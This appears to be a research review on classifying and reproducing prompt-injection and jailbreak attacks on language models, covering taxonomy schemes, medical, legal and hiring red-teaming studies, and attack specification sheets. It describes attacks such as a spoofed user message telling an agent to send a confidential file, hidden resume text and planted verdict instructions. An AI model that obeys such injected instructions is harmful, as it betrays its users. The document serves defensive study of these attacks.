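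Attackers can combine techniques in one prompt, and a single label then hides how much each technique contributed. For example, a test might use 100 prompts that all give the model a persona, half of which also forbid it to refuse. If 5 of the 50 persona-only prompts and 25 of the 50 combined prompts succeed, labelling them all "role-play" gives a single success rate of 30%. Recording both techniques shows that the persona alone worked 10% of the time and the combination 50%, which suggests that most of the effect came from forbidding refusal.

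Leaving mixed attacks out of a taxonomy matters more if they are common. After correcting for labelling errors, Damianakis and Psounis estimate that 60% of the templates from public benchmarks belong to two or more classes. That figure overstates the problem, because nearly every injection counts as instruction manipulation, so any second feature puts it in two classes. Three or more classes is a fairer threshold. About 20% of the benchmark templates meet it, compared with about 75% of the templates from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. A taxonomy without mixed attacks may therefore be adequate for most benchmark templates but miss many of the attacks written by people trying to beat a defence.

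Giving each attack several labels also splits the data into small groups. The 4,663 benchmark templates contain 41 different combinations of classes, and 631 when techniques are included, which leaves an average of about seven templates per combination. Success rates for groups that small would be mostly noise. The choice is easier for MLCommons because it makes its own attack prompts and can pick techniques with one clear mechanism. Damianakis and Psounis had to label prompts that other people had written.

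A dataset can combine the two approaches by storing every label for each attack and using a published rule to pick the dominant one for the headline count. If it stores only one label per attack, recovering the others means reading the attacks again. The rule has to define "dominant". Testers could measure dominance by removing one element at a time and rerunning the attack, though this would take many extra runs that judging from the text avoids.

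### One message in four schemes

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office tasks while reading tool outputs that may contain an attack. One of its attack templates imitates a message from the user. The message appears inside a tag that labels it as information, and it is marked as important, addressed to the model by name and signed with the user's name. It instructs the model to do another task before the original one. Suppose this other task is to send a confidential file to a stranger.

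| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the message goes |
|---|---|---|
| PIAtlas | Construction | Structural spoofing for the tag, social engineering for the false identity, instruction manipulation for the extra step |
| NIST | The attacker's objective and capability | An attack on privacy by someone who can alter what the agent reads |
| OWASP | Risk, then delivery and other features | Prompt injection, indirect |
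| MLCommons | How a single typed prompt gets past the safeguards | Out of scope |

Small changes to the message can alter its classification in one scheme but not in another. If the message asks the agent to delete a file instead of sending one, its NIST objective changes but its PIAtlas classes stay the same. If the tag is removed, the message loses one of its three PIAtlas classes but keeps its place in the other schemes. If an attacker types the message into the chat window, its OWASP label changes from indirect to direct.

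Maple and colleagues exclude the AgentDojo message because it arrives in a tool's output. Indirect injections are harder to test under controlled conditions because they involve several components and the origin of the text may be unclear. If a user typed the message instead, it would still be out of scope, because a jailbreak must also seek something that safety training forbids. Even if it did, an annotator would have to decide whether the tag or the false identity was dominant. A good result on the MLCommons benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model would resist the AgentDojo message.

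Someone choosing a scheme can start from the decision it has to support. A company writing a risk register needs to classify attacks by goal and consequence, while a team filtering incoming documents needs to classify them by delivery. Developers deciding which weakness to train against need to classify them by construction. A dataset that records request, delivery, construction and search method in separate fields can serve all of them, and its makers do not have to predict which question will come up later.

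### Whether six classes are enough

Damianakis and Psounis call their list of six classes a heuristic. That it covers every possible construction is, they say, a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. Their main evidence is that none of the 1,488 categories in the 44 schemes required a seventh class.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a category had little chance of failing the test. They assigned the 709 categories that did not describe construction to another axis. A category that did describe construction but matched none of the more specific classes could go under instruction manipulation, which is broad enough to include commands, indirect phrasing and conditional rules. They also made all the placements themselves. In a stricter test, outside annotators would place the categories and could answer that a category concerns construction but fits none of the classes.

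The conditions for adding a class may also delay the listing of a real discovery. An attack that works through an unknown part of the text would first have to appear in three independent sources, which is a sensible guard against fads. But it would also need its own kind of defence, so an attack that nobody knew how to stop could not become a class, even though that is when defenders would most want to see it listed.

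PIAtlas classifies only text, which leaves other gaps. It excludes altered images and sounds that contain no readable instruction. It also excludes how an attack is delivered, which often matters more in practice. Damianakis and Psounis broke down 13 publicly disclosed incidents and needed no more than three classes for any of them. Much of the ingenuity lay in how the text arrived or stayed hidden. In one case, researchers at the browser company Brave hijacked Perplexity's Comet browser with a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. PIAtlas labels this a plain command, just as it would if the instruction were fully visible.

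The six decisions are a simplified account of how a model behaves, and experiments on models could show that parts of it are wrong. For example, PIAtlas separates a false source shown by formatting from a false identity claimed in prose. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh role labels, which is a reason to re-examine that boundary. If models use formatting and prose in the same way to infer who is speaking, the two classes overlap more than the rules suggest, and false identity claims might belong with structural spoofing instead of social engineering.

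A direct test for a seventh class would compare two injections that share the same request and delivery and match on all six parts. If one reliably succeeded more often, something outside those six parts would have to explain the difference. Such pairs are hard to write because even rewording an instruction can count as obfuscation. For now, users can treat the classes as a working list with little risk, because Damianakis and Psounis have published the quoted words behind every label, so anyone who redraws the classes can re-sort the same attacks.

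## Why medicine, law and hiring have different lists of attacks

Lists of attacks differ between professions as well as between classification schemes. Tests of medical models include anxious patients, missing information and careless requests for patient records. Legal tests add an irrelevant statute or a bystander's opinion to the facts of a case, and studies of hiring cover white text on a white page. Some differences come from the documents each profession uses and the people who write them. Others arose because researchers in separate fields gave the same technique different names.

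### Medical tests include honest questions

Red teaming means probing a system for failures before other people run into them. Security researchers usually start from someone who wants the model to fail, but medical testers often do not. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models from the viewpoints of a patient, a clinician and a general user. For the patient's viewpoint, GPT-4o wrote questions in five categories, including harmful advice and overconfident diagnosis. A second model filtered them and people reviewed them, leaving 466. One is whether to stop taking insulin when blood sugar is low. The danger there is a confident wrong answer, not a user trying to trick the model. Yet the paper also describes red teaming as the use of "malicious inputs", which does not fit most of these questions.

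The clinicians' questions come from an existing dataset of requests that break the American Medical Association's code of ethics. Which model scores as safer can depend on whether the questions take a patient's or a clinician's viewpoint. On a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is safer, the general model Llama 3 scored 2.2 on the patients' questions and its medical variant Med42 scored 2.0. On the clinicians' questions, Llama 3 was safer, scoring 1.57 to Med42's 1.82.

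In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) also count ordinary confusion as adversarial. Their edits reword a case, change the patient's demographic details, leave out context or add conflicting details. Three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios in nine categories, and the team tested eleven models on 690 of them. GPT-5 scored the answers on seven dimensions, and people checked 10% of them, including all the high-risk ones. Average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.97 but scored zero on at least one scenario, which supports the researchers' view that the worst result matters more than the average. Human reviewers also found that GPT-5 gave too much credit to answers that sounded sympathetic but left out a safety step. Because not every scenario had to contain an edit, the averages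 do not show how much the edits lowered scores.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a security test, because its automated agents keep revising a question until the model fails or the agents run out of attempts. In one test, the agents took 100 exam questions that each model had answered correctly and changed them over up to five rounds, for example by adding a distracting story, extra answer options or a physically impossible measurement. About 94% of the correct answers became wrong.

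For privacy, Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaking American or European privacy law. The models, which are now old, complied with 86% of them before the agents disguised any. A system message telling the models to follow the law reduced this to 67%. The agents then disguised the requests that had failed, for instance by giving a kind motive or drawing attention to another problem.

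A third test used 415 clinical scenarios to check for bias. Adding one sentence that appealed to authority, recent experience or a similar mental shortcut changed the model's recommendation in 81% of cases. Changes to the patient's identity, way of speaking and mood each altered it in about 24% of cases.

Pan and colleagues call every failure in these three tests a jailbreak. The changed exam answers are not jailbreaks by the usual definition, because a model has no reason to refuse an exam question. The 94% therefore cannot be compared with a success rate on a dataset such as JailbreakBench. The 86% for privacy comes from requests that a model should refuse, but it measures how often models comply when no one uses an attack technique.

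### Legal tests follow the steps of a judgment

*J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) organises its attacks around the syllogism, an argument in which a general rule and a particular fact lead to a conclusion. In a criminal case, the rule is the statute, the fact is what the defendant did and the conclusion is the offence. The attacks insert misleading material at each level. A model reads a case and chooses between the correct offence and three that lawyers easily confuse with it. The main results cover five models, now old, on 3,323 Chinese cases.

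They measure damage as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes:

drop = 1 − (accuracy under attack / original accuracy)

For example, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Chinese chose correctly in 67.9% of cases. When the prompt also included a legal professional's opinion that the defendant had committed one of the other offences, its accuracy fell to 37.9%, a relative drop of 44%.

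| Level | What the attack does | Drop across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Adds the statute for a similar but wrong offence | 3% to 31% |
| Rule | Mentions a similar offence in the question | 11% to 27% |
| Facts | Replaces an ordinary word with an ordinary synonym | −1% to 0% |
| Facts | Replaces legally important words with ordinary synonyms | 0% to 2% |
| Facts | Replaces legally important words with legal synonyms | 5% to 10% |
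| Facts | Adds the legal elements of a similar offence | 11% to 37% |
| Conclusion | Reports a pupil's opinion that names a wrong offence | 8% to 38% |
| Conclusion | Reports a lawyer's or judge's opinion that names a wrong offence | 19% to 44% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that legal attacks do more damage than general ones. The best evidence is the two rows on legally important words, because the attacks target the same kind of words and differ only in the replacements. The larger drops are harder to interpret because the added opinions and statutes point towards a particular wrong answer, while the general attacks, such as ordinary synonyms or a remark about the weather, do not. For Llama 3, the pupil's opinion did nearly as much damage as the professional's, even though a pupil has no legal authority. Much of the effect may therefore come from naming a wrong answer, which a tester could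 do in any field.

Other legal tests require less knowledge of law. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) adds random characters to law exam questions, as a bad scan might, or uses software to replace words with others that fit the context. With the extra characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered 74% of the English multiple-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy on the German ones fell from 51% to 47%.

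### Hiring studies look at what applicants do

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume an applicant who wants a better result than the resume deserves. The applicant controls every detail of a PDF and knows that employers use automated screening, but cannot inspect or query the system. The researchers searched 196,682 real resumes from the recruitment platform hireEZ for text that software can extract but a person cannot see. Applicants can hide text by making it tiny, matching its colour to the background, placing it off the page or putting it in a hidden layer. A program flagged suspicious formatting, and a model then judged whether the hidden text was meant to influence screening.

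The search flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1%. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. In more than nine in ten of the flagged resumes, the hidden text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, and contained no instruction to a model. No applicant had used text from a numerical optimiser such as GCG.

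The true rate could be lower or higher than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues call a lower bound. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, and removing those would bring the rate down to 0.9%. To look for missed cases, they read 100 resumes that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text. However, a sample of that size would contain no hidden text about one time in eight even if 2% of the passed resumes had some. The data also include no hiring decisions, so they measure how often applicants tried this but not whether it helped them.

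### Who can write into the input

The lists may differ because the writer of a document has more to gain in some fields than in others. Job applicants, for example, write their own resumes and benefit if the screening system overrates them. They were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models was common, presumably to fool simpler keyword searches. The technique then carried over to the new systems.

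Most patients want a correct answer, so medical testers have good reason to worry about misunderstandings. One question in Corbeil and colleagues' set, however, is a request for a prescription for Adderall, a stimulant. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), which describes a medical model, also includes requests for unauthorised prescriptions among about 10,000 adversarial questions in Chinese.

For law, Hu and colleagues collected mistakes that legal professionals might make, such as typing errors and retrieving the wrong statute. Incentives don't explain this choice. The parties to a case write much of what a court reads, and each wants a particular verdict, so a list based on incentives would have hidden instructions near the top.

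Instructions do work as attacks on legal text. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a test that added a false registry note to the facts of human-rights cases, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models gave that verdict in 73% to 96% of cases. These figures overstate the attack's effect, because a model may have found a violation without the note. The verdict changed in only 19% to 41% of cases, but that range understates the effect, because the attack could not change the verdict when the model already found a violation. Rewording the question, without any attack, changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. With 30 cases per model, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the high compliance rates give no reason to leave instructions off a list of legal attacks.

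### Which outcome does harm

A wrong answer from a medical model can injure the person who asked, so medical testers count unintended errors. Leaked records and worse advice for some groups of patients also do harm, so medical frameworks cover safety, privacy and fairness together. A legal model can do harm by naming the wrong offence or sentence. In hiring, a successful attack helps the attacker and harms the employer and the other applicants.

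These differences explain much about the requests on each list but little about how the attacks are built, because the same misleading sentence can produce a wrong diagnosis or a wrong verdict. They also don't explain some gaps. Resumes and case files are full of personal information, but the resume study and *J&H* do not test for leaks. Tests for fairness have spread between fields more easily. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes changes to a defendant's gender, ethnicity and wealth in its legal tests, much as Pan and colleagues change a patient's identity. The harms overlap more than the lists do, so someone drawing up a list for one field could usefully check the lists from the others.

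### Which edits leave the document valid

A test of changed wording is valid only if the tester knows the right answer after the edit. In a film review, replacing "silly" with "foolish" leaves a negative review negative. "Steals" and "swindles" are also close in everyday speech, but replacing the first with the second in a statute changes the offence from theft to fraud. A model that then gives a different answer has read the text correctly, but a tester who treats the two words as synonyms will record a successful attack. In medicine, a patient who reports feeling dizzy and one who reports feeling faint may mean the same thing or may need different tests.

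Chen and colleagues build their evaluation around this problem. Let *x* be a case, *τ*(*x*) the edited case and *f* the model. If the edit is legally irrelevant, the answer should stay the same:

*f*(*τ*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

If the edit matters, the answer should match the new correct label:

*f*(*τ*(*x*)) = *y*_τ

Irrelevant edits include paraphrases, statutes that do not apply and instructions to reach a certain verdict. Edits that matter include changing intent to negligence, raising the amount of money involved or adding facts that support self-defence. A model that ignored every edit, including those that matter, would get a perfect score on a test with only irrelevant edits.

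GPT-5.2, the baseline in this study, had the opposite weakness. When the facts changed in a way that mattered, it scored 0.74 for changing its answer and 0.69 for choosing the right statutes. Under attacks that should have made no difference, it kept the same set of statutes only about 6% of the time. This measure is strict, because adding or dropping one statute counts as a change. Even so, the first test alone might have made the model look sensitive to legal detail. In groups of easily confused offences, it picked exactly the right statutes 59% of the time. The researchers also built a system that combined the same model with a logic program to check whether each statute applied, and it reached 89%.

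The task also affects whether an edit is valid. Hu and colleagues add a statement about an earlier crime and expect the predicted offence to stay the same, because a past crime does not determine which offence the defendant has committed now. Chen and colleagues list repeat offending among the conditions that can properly change an outcome, because their outcomes include the punishment.

Some of the edits in *J&H* are questionable for this reason. One attack adds the legal elements of a similar offence to the end of the case facts. Hu and colleagues say that their attacks leave the facts unchanged, but a reader might take the added lines as further facts about the defendant, which could change the right answer. The added opinions are less of a problem because the prompt tells the model to decide from the facts. In other settings, though, it could be sensible to give a judge's opinion some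 weight.

Automatic word replacement is riskier because the software that Ioannou and colleagues use picks words that fit the surrounding text, and "intentionally" and "negligently" fit many of the same sentences. They normally changed 30% of the words, but only 15% in datasets where the text became too distorted. The lower rate leaves the text more readable, but replacing a single word can still change the offence. Without a legal check on each replacement, part of any fall in accuracy could come from questions whose right answer has changed.

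One of Pan and colleagues' medical attacks deliberately changes the right answer by reversing the question, for example to ask which option is not a treatment. This caused errors in 60% of cases on average, more than any of their other changes to exam questions. It tests careful reading fairly if the tester updates the answer key, but it belongs with Chen and colleagues' edits that matter. A combined error rate for this attack and one that adds a distracting story would not show whether models miss relevant changes or respond to irrelevant ones.

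Testers can avoid part of the problem by editing the reference material. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) do this for both law and medicine in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, keeping the question and its answer the same. Their legal edits change dates, the scope of a rule or which rule takes priority. Their medical edits change symptoms, patient characteristics or the described mechanism of a disease. Distracting context is the only type of edit used in both domains. The prompt allows the model to disregard material that looks misleading.

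Molfetta and colleagues found that reliable sources consistently helped models with medical questions, but that models struggled to tell useful legal citations from misleading ones. They attribute this to the fact that a legal statement can be true in one country or year and false in another. That is plausible, but some of the gap may also come from how the datasets were made. A model wrote the legal questions from real EU legislation, while the medical questions came from an existing exam dataset and a model wrote the accompanying passages.

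In hiring, an edit usually counts as valid if a person sees no change in the resume. Hidden keywords pass this test, but they change the claims about the applicant. If those claims are true, a screening system that counts them may even reach a fairer result. Zhang and colleagues still treat hidden, job-related text as an attack, whether or not it is accurate. Under the legal standard, which requires the facts to stay the same, most of the attacks they found would be invalid.

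### How much expertise an attack needs

Building medical and legal tests takes far more specialist work than hiding text in a PDF. Ten law graduate students listed easily confused crimes for *J&H*, and legal experts compiled its synonyms. For *SafeMed-R1*, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks over two months. At least two licensed clinicians examined each item the model failed five times, and the team removed or rewrote items the experts could not agree on.

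Most of this expertise goes into checking the test, because a tester has to know that the original answer is still right. An attacker needs only a wrong answer from the model. The pupil's opinion in *J&H* requires no legal training beyond the name of a similar offence, and it cut a model's accuracy by up to 38%. GPT-4o wrote the patients' questions for Corbeil and colleagues, and a Gemini model wrote the misleading passages for Molfetta and colleagues. The need for specialists explains why medical and legal datasets are expensive to build, but it is poor evidence that real attackers would need the same training. It may also affect which attacks get tested, since a team without lawyers can add typing errors more easily than it can compile legal synonyms.

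### One technique under several names

If a field's research tradition influences its list of attacks, the same edit should appear under different names in different fields. For example, adding a sentence that suggests a wrong answer has a different name depending on the field.

| Study | What the sentence contains | What the researchers call it |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | An appeal to authority or another mental shortcut | Cognitive-bias priming, with success counted as a jailbreak |
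| Hu and colleagues | A bystander's or professional's view of the offence | Expert opinion attack |
| Chen and colleagues | An irrelevant expert opinion | Conclusion-level robustness |
| Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding* | The user's own belief in a different answer | User belief |

PIAtlas would class an appeal to authority as social engineering if it came with an instruction. A sentence giving a judge's view carries more authority than one giving a patient's guess, but the two are similar enough to be variants of one technique.

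Li and colleagues study how ordinary differences in wording affect medical answers. They present this work as a complement to red teaming and would object to calling their edits attacks. One of their edits adds a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety, which they class as normal variation. Pan and colleagues have an agent add anxiety to a patient's account, and they count a changed recommendation as a jailbreak. The two edits are much the same but are chosen differently. Pan and colleagues' agent picks the change most likely to alter the answer, so its success rate is close to a worst case. Li and colleagues apply their edit to every question, so their results better reflect what happens to a typical user.

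The naming problem has larger consequences in hiring. Zhang and colleagues call all the hidden text in their resumes prompt injection, and divide it into "instruction injection" and "data injection". If prompt injection means text that overrides an application's instructions, hidden keywords do not qualify. Only about 140 of the flagged resumes contained instructions, so the rate under this narrower definition is 0.07% of all resumes, not 1%. Readers who saw only the 1% figure could overestimate by a factor of about fifteen how many applicants try to instruct a model.

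The broad label can also mislead buyers of defences. Zhang and colleagues tried three existing prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor found seven. Both are designed to recognise suspicious instructions, but a hidden list of programming languages reads like ordinary resume text. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged so many ordinary resumes that fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page works better because it does not depend on the content of the hidden text.

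### Which differences a shared scheme would remove

Recording each attack's request, construction, delivery and search method separately would remove much of the variation in names. An expert opinion attack on a legal model and an appeal to authority in a medical scenario would have similar constructions but different requests. Hidden keywords and the unhelpful statutes in *J&H* would both count as misleading content without an instruction, although people cannot see the keywords. A catalogue could reserve "jailbreak" for requests that a model should refuse and list changed exam answers as errors. It could also record whether the writer is hostile, self-interested or confused, so that Li and colleagues and Pan and colleagues could describe the same edit without having to agree that it is an attack.

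Other differences would remain even if every field used the same terms. A job applicant can hide white text in a PDF, but a patient typing into a chat window cannot. A legal model gives verdicts and a screening tool ranks people, so the two need different definitions of a successful attack. Testers also need specialists to decide which edits preserve the right answer, and those decisions do not always apply in other fields or countries. A shared scheme can list synonym replacement once and require testers to say who checked the replacements, but each field, and in law each legal system, still needs its own list of safe replacements. The synonyms in *J&H*, for example, are meant for Chinese criminal law, and the same words may distinguish two offences in another legal system.

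## Writing an attack so that others can repeat it

A reader who knows an attack's name and class can tell roughly what the testers did. To repeat the test, the reader also needs to know which part of the input the attack changed, how many tries it had, whether it used other models and when the search stopped. A specification records these choices.

### The four parts and what they leave out

Around 2020, toolkits for attacking text classifiers, such as TextAttack, described every attack in four parts. The goal is the result the attacker wants, such as making the classifier mark a negative film review as positive. The constraints limit what the attacker may change, for example by allowing only synonyms that fit the grammar and changes to at most one word in five. The transformation is the type of change, here replacing a word with a synonym. The search method determines which words to try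 first and which changes to keep. Researchers could change one part and keep the other three fixed to find out whether a new attack did better because of its synonyms or because it searched for longer.

Attacks on language models have the same four parts, but the goal and the constraints are harder to define. The goal is a request, and a judge has to decide whether the model's answer fulfils it. Limits on wording mean little when an attacker can type anything, so testers set other limits. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) allows suffixes of any length, but attackers may not edit the system prompt or write the opening words of the model's answer.

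Five further choices hardly matter for a classifier, which reads one text and normally gives it the same label every time:

- The input region is the part of the model's input that the attack changes, such as the user's message, an earlier turn or a tool's output.
- Attempts include the tries spent on finding a prompt and the answers sampled once the prompt is ready.
- Helper models write, revise or score the attack text.
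- Settings cover the target's version, system prompt, filters and sampling.
- The stopping rule states when the attacker gives up, and whether a success ends the search early.

Attacks with the same name can differ greatly in their input region alone. Response Attack is a jailbreak that prepares a model with earlier text before making the harmful request. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) runs it over several conversation turns. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu et al., 2026) runs a version that fits into one message, because its platform handles only single messages.

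### Building blocks and input layers

Attackers often combine techniques, so a specification also has to record how they fit together. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which explains the method behind FAR.AI's test of four models, offers a vocabulary for this. A primitive is a single technique, and a composite is an arrangement of two or more primitives. A variant has every detail filled in, such as which data format the prompt imitates, so testers can run and score it.

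The leaderboard uses 67 primitives. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and could work alone. Another 21 are augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, which support the request without containing it. Another 17 are transforms, which encode the text or turn it into an image. The remaining six are follow-ups, fixed messages sent after the model's first answer.

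Each primitive acts on one or more of five input layers: the system prompt, the message history, the user prompt, the tools and the follow-up. Recording the layer distinguishes a persona in the system prompt from the same persona in a user's message, where the model should give it less authority. But FAR.AI tested each variant as a single user message with optional follow-ups, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that arrive through a tool.

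The primitives allow more than 100 million valid variants, so the way testers choose among them is part of the search method. Of 1,000 random variants, 63 (6%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one risk domain, compared with 385 (77%) of 500 variants that one experienced tester put together from the same primitives. The choice of combinations accounts for the difference. Another group could repeat the random draw from a short description, but would need the list of the tester's variants to repeat the expert's choices.

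Timm and colleagues also distinguish fixed attacks from adaptive ones. In a fixed attack, a helper model may rewrite the prompt once, as long as it never sees the target's answer. They leave adaptive attacks such as GCG, which revise the prompt in response to the target, for later editions because running a search against each model would cost too much.

The testers also follow an explicit stopping rule. They try each variant on eight requests per domain and drop it if it works on fewer than half. They try the remaining variants on 24 new requests, with the same threshold, and then on all 72 in the domain, where a variant must succeed on at least 75%. If requests behaved independently, a variant that worked on 75% of them would fail the first screen only about 3% of the time, so this screening should discard few universal jailbreaks.

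### Records that a program can read

A written specification helps one reader at a time. If the same information sits in fixed fields, a program can search thousands of results for pairs that differ in only one respect. Hong and colleagues write each result as

⟨*M*, *A*, *D*, *S*, *J*⟩

where *M* is the target model, *A* the attack, *D* any defence around the model, *S* the dataset and *J* the judge. Each letter stands for a configured version and not only a name. The attack includes its helper model and query budget, for example, so changing the helper produces a different *A*. They treat two results as directly comparable only if the parts and their relevant settings match. Their platform saves these settings with every prompt, answer, verdict, query count and date.

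A threat model can go into the same kind of record. Separate fields can specify the attacker's access (text only, token probabilities as well, or gradients), the number of queries the attacker can make, and the input layers the attacker controls. These fields would have settled the disagreement about whether the genetic AutoDAN is white-box or black-box, because they would show that it needs probabilities but no gradients.

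Fields still cannot guarantee that the code does what its name suggests. The platform of Hong and colleagues includes a defence called a perplexity filter, named after a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The paper they cite for it uses the filter to detect suspicious prompts. Their version instead compares several answers from the target model and returns the least unexpected one, or a refusal if none passes the filter. They describe this difference, but a reader who saw only the name would assume that both defences screen prompts.

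Software faults can also change a result when every recorded setting matches. GCG optimises a suffix as a sequence of tokens, but a chatbot user can only type text. When the software converts that text back into tokens, the end of the suffix can merge with the start of whatever follows it, so the model reads a different sequence from the one GCG optimised. Earlier toolkits missed these merges because they checked the suffix by itself, whereas *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. Across 3,000 GCG runs, this ruled out 2% more candidate sequences than existing checks and affected 94% of the runs. Combined with other tokenisation fixes, it raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, even though the model weights, requests and algorithm stayed the same.

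The toolbox gives its twelve attack algorithms a common interface. Each takes settings, a model, the model's tokeniser and a dataset, and returns results in the same format. The toolbox also stores the exact tokens the model received at every step, including the system message. Some message templates insert the current date, so rerunning the same code a week later can send the model different text.

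### A specification sheet for the duck pond

The council's harmless sentence about the duck pond makes a safe example. This sheet describes an invented test of it and gives the sentence's properties but not its wording.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Duck-pond mention, an indirect prompt injection |
| Request | Mention the duck pond in a summary of a report on another subject |
| Attacker's access | Can edit a report before publication; cannot query the target model or see its settings |
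| Host documents | 60 council reports of 5 to 20 pages, none of which mentions a pond |
| Allowed changes | One added sentence of at most 25 words; no deletions or rewording |
| Input region and delivery | A retrieved PDF; last line of body text on page 2; visible black type |
| Construction | A plain instruction with one reason, which the sentence attributes to the council's editor |
| Transformation | Insert the same sentence, unchanged, in every report |
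| Search method | A person wrote five sentences and kept the one that worked most often on ten other reports |
| Helper models | One open model, used only to compare the five sentences; version recorded |
| Target settings | Model version, date, full system prompt, temperature, length limit, filters and PDF converter |
| Attempts | Three summaries of each report |
| Stopping rule | Produce all 180 summaries even after a success; rerun only after a technical error |
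| Success | The summary mentions the pond, according to a written rule |
| Comparison run | The same reports without the sentence, under the same settings |
| Attack text | Stored with the results under a version number |

Construction and transformation have separate rows because construction concerns persuasion and transformation specifies what a program does to each document. The PDF converter also needs recording, because it could drop or move the sentence before the text reaches the model. The comparison run omits the attack and measures how often a summary mentions the pond anyway, perhaps because the model invents one.

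A second tester who has only the label "indirect injection, social engineering" could use white text, a longer sentence and ten attempts, and reasonably call it the same attack. If testers use the sheet, one who moves the sentence to a footnote changes one row, so a reader can see what might explain a different result.

### Turning papers into code

Most published attacks come without such a sheet, so anyone who wants to run one has to reconstruct it from the paper. Fang and colleagues automate this with a system that turns a paper into a code module. Every module has the same entry point, declares its parameters with their types and defaults, and relies on a shared framework for the dataset and the judge. On average, 82.5% of the code needed to run an attack is shared.

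Three AI agents divide the job. A planner reads the whole paper, including appendices, and writes out the algorithm, prompts, default values and limits on attempts. A coder turns the plan into a module. An auditor compares the code with the plan line by line and sends back a list of faults. If the paper doesn't specify something, the agents consult the original researchers' code if it exists. The process takes 28 minutes on average.

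The auditor approves a module only if every step appears in the right order, all the prompts and parameters match, and nothing undocumented changes the attack's behaviour. It may not add requirements of its own. It never runs the code, and a separate test checks only that the module works on at least one example. After a set number of rounds, the system measures the success rate even if the auditor has not approved the module.

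A more serious weakness is that the auditor relies mainly on the plan, so it can approve an implementation that faithfully follows a mistaken plan. Fang and colleagues tested how much the plan matters by using another model, Kimi K2.5, as the planner. The success rate of GTA, an attack built on game-theory scenarios, fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner it was 94%, so a poor plan reduced the success rate more than having no plan did.

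The researchers also checked some copies by hand. For one attack, which rewrites a request up to 20 times and stops when it succeeds, the original and the copy succeeded on the same two of three requests. The researchers then scored four other copies on eight criteria, and all passed, with 12 to 16 points out of 16. The copy of ReNeLLM scored 13 but succeeded 13.5 percentage points more often than the ReNeLLM paper reports, so code can pass a careful reading and still give a noticeably different success rate. The copy uses one fixed value for a sampling setting, where the original draws a new value for each call, but nobody has shown that this caused the gap.

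### What the average gap hides

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks, including several variants from the same papers. They ran each in one setting from its original paper, with the same target model and, where practical, the same judge. If *p* is the published success rate of an attack and *r* the reproduced rate, the mean gap over *n* attacks is

(1/*n*) Σ (*r* − *p*)

It came to +0.26 percentage points, which the researchers present as evidence of high fidelity. But in this average, a copy that succeeds 20 points too often cancels one that succeeds 20 points too rarely. The mean absolute gap avoids the problem by ignoring the direction of each error:

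(1/*n*) Σ |*r* − *p*|

The mean absolute gap between the copies and the originals was 5.7 points. Individual gaps ran from −16 to +20, and six of the 30 were larger than 10 points. Three of the printed gaps do not match the rates beside them, and recalculating from the rates gives a mean absolute gap of 5.9. The mean signed gap shows that the copies as a whole were neither much stronger nor much weaker than the originals. The mean absolute gap is more useful to someone who wants to replace one original with its copy, because it gives the typical size of the error.

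The small mean also combines two groups with opposite errors. The agents had the original code for 22 attacks, and the success rates of those copies were about 2 points higher than published. They had only the paper for the other eight, and the success rates of those copies were about 4.5 points lower. The missing code may not explain all of that shortfall, because an AI judge replaced the original human judges for three of the eight.

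The procedure pushed the mean upwards. If a copy fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent tried to repair it, and the system kept the repaired version only if it did at least as well. No agent tried to correct copies that exceeded the published rate by more than 10 points. Repairs were attempted on six attacks, which raised the overall mean by about two points. Without them, the mean gap would have been clearly negative. A fairer procedure would investigate large gaps in both directions.

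Some copies overshot because they improved on the original attack. SATA-MLM, the attack with the +20 gap, hides a key word in the request and gets the model to work it out. The copy retried more persistently than the original and stayed focused on the main hidden word, so fewer attempts failed for technical reasons. It may be a better attack, but retries belong in the specification because a copy that changes them no longer measures the published technique.

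Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code to see what it contributes. The published success rates averaged 77.0%, compared with 66.5% for copies made from the papers alone and 86.3% for copies made with the code. The code made the attacks much stronger but brought the average only slightly closer to the published figure, from 10.5 points below it to 9.3 points above. The five attacks are not a typical sample, because the researchers included some with unusually large gains. Still, the gap between the two sets of copies shows how many working details the papers leave out, such as default values and the exact output format a prompt demands.

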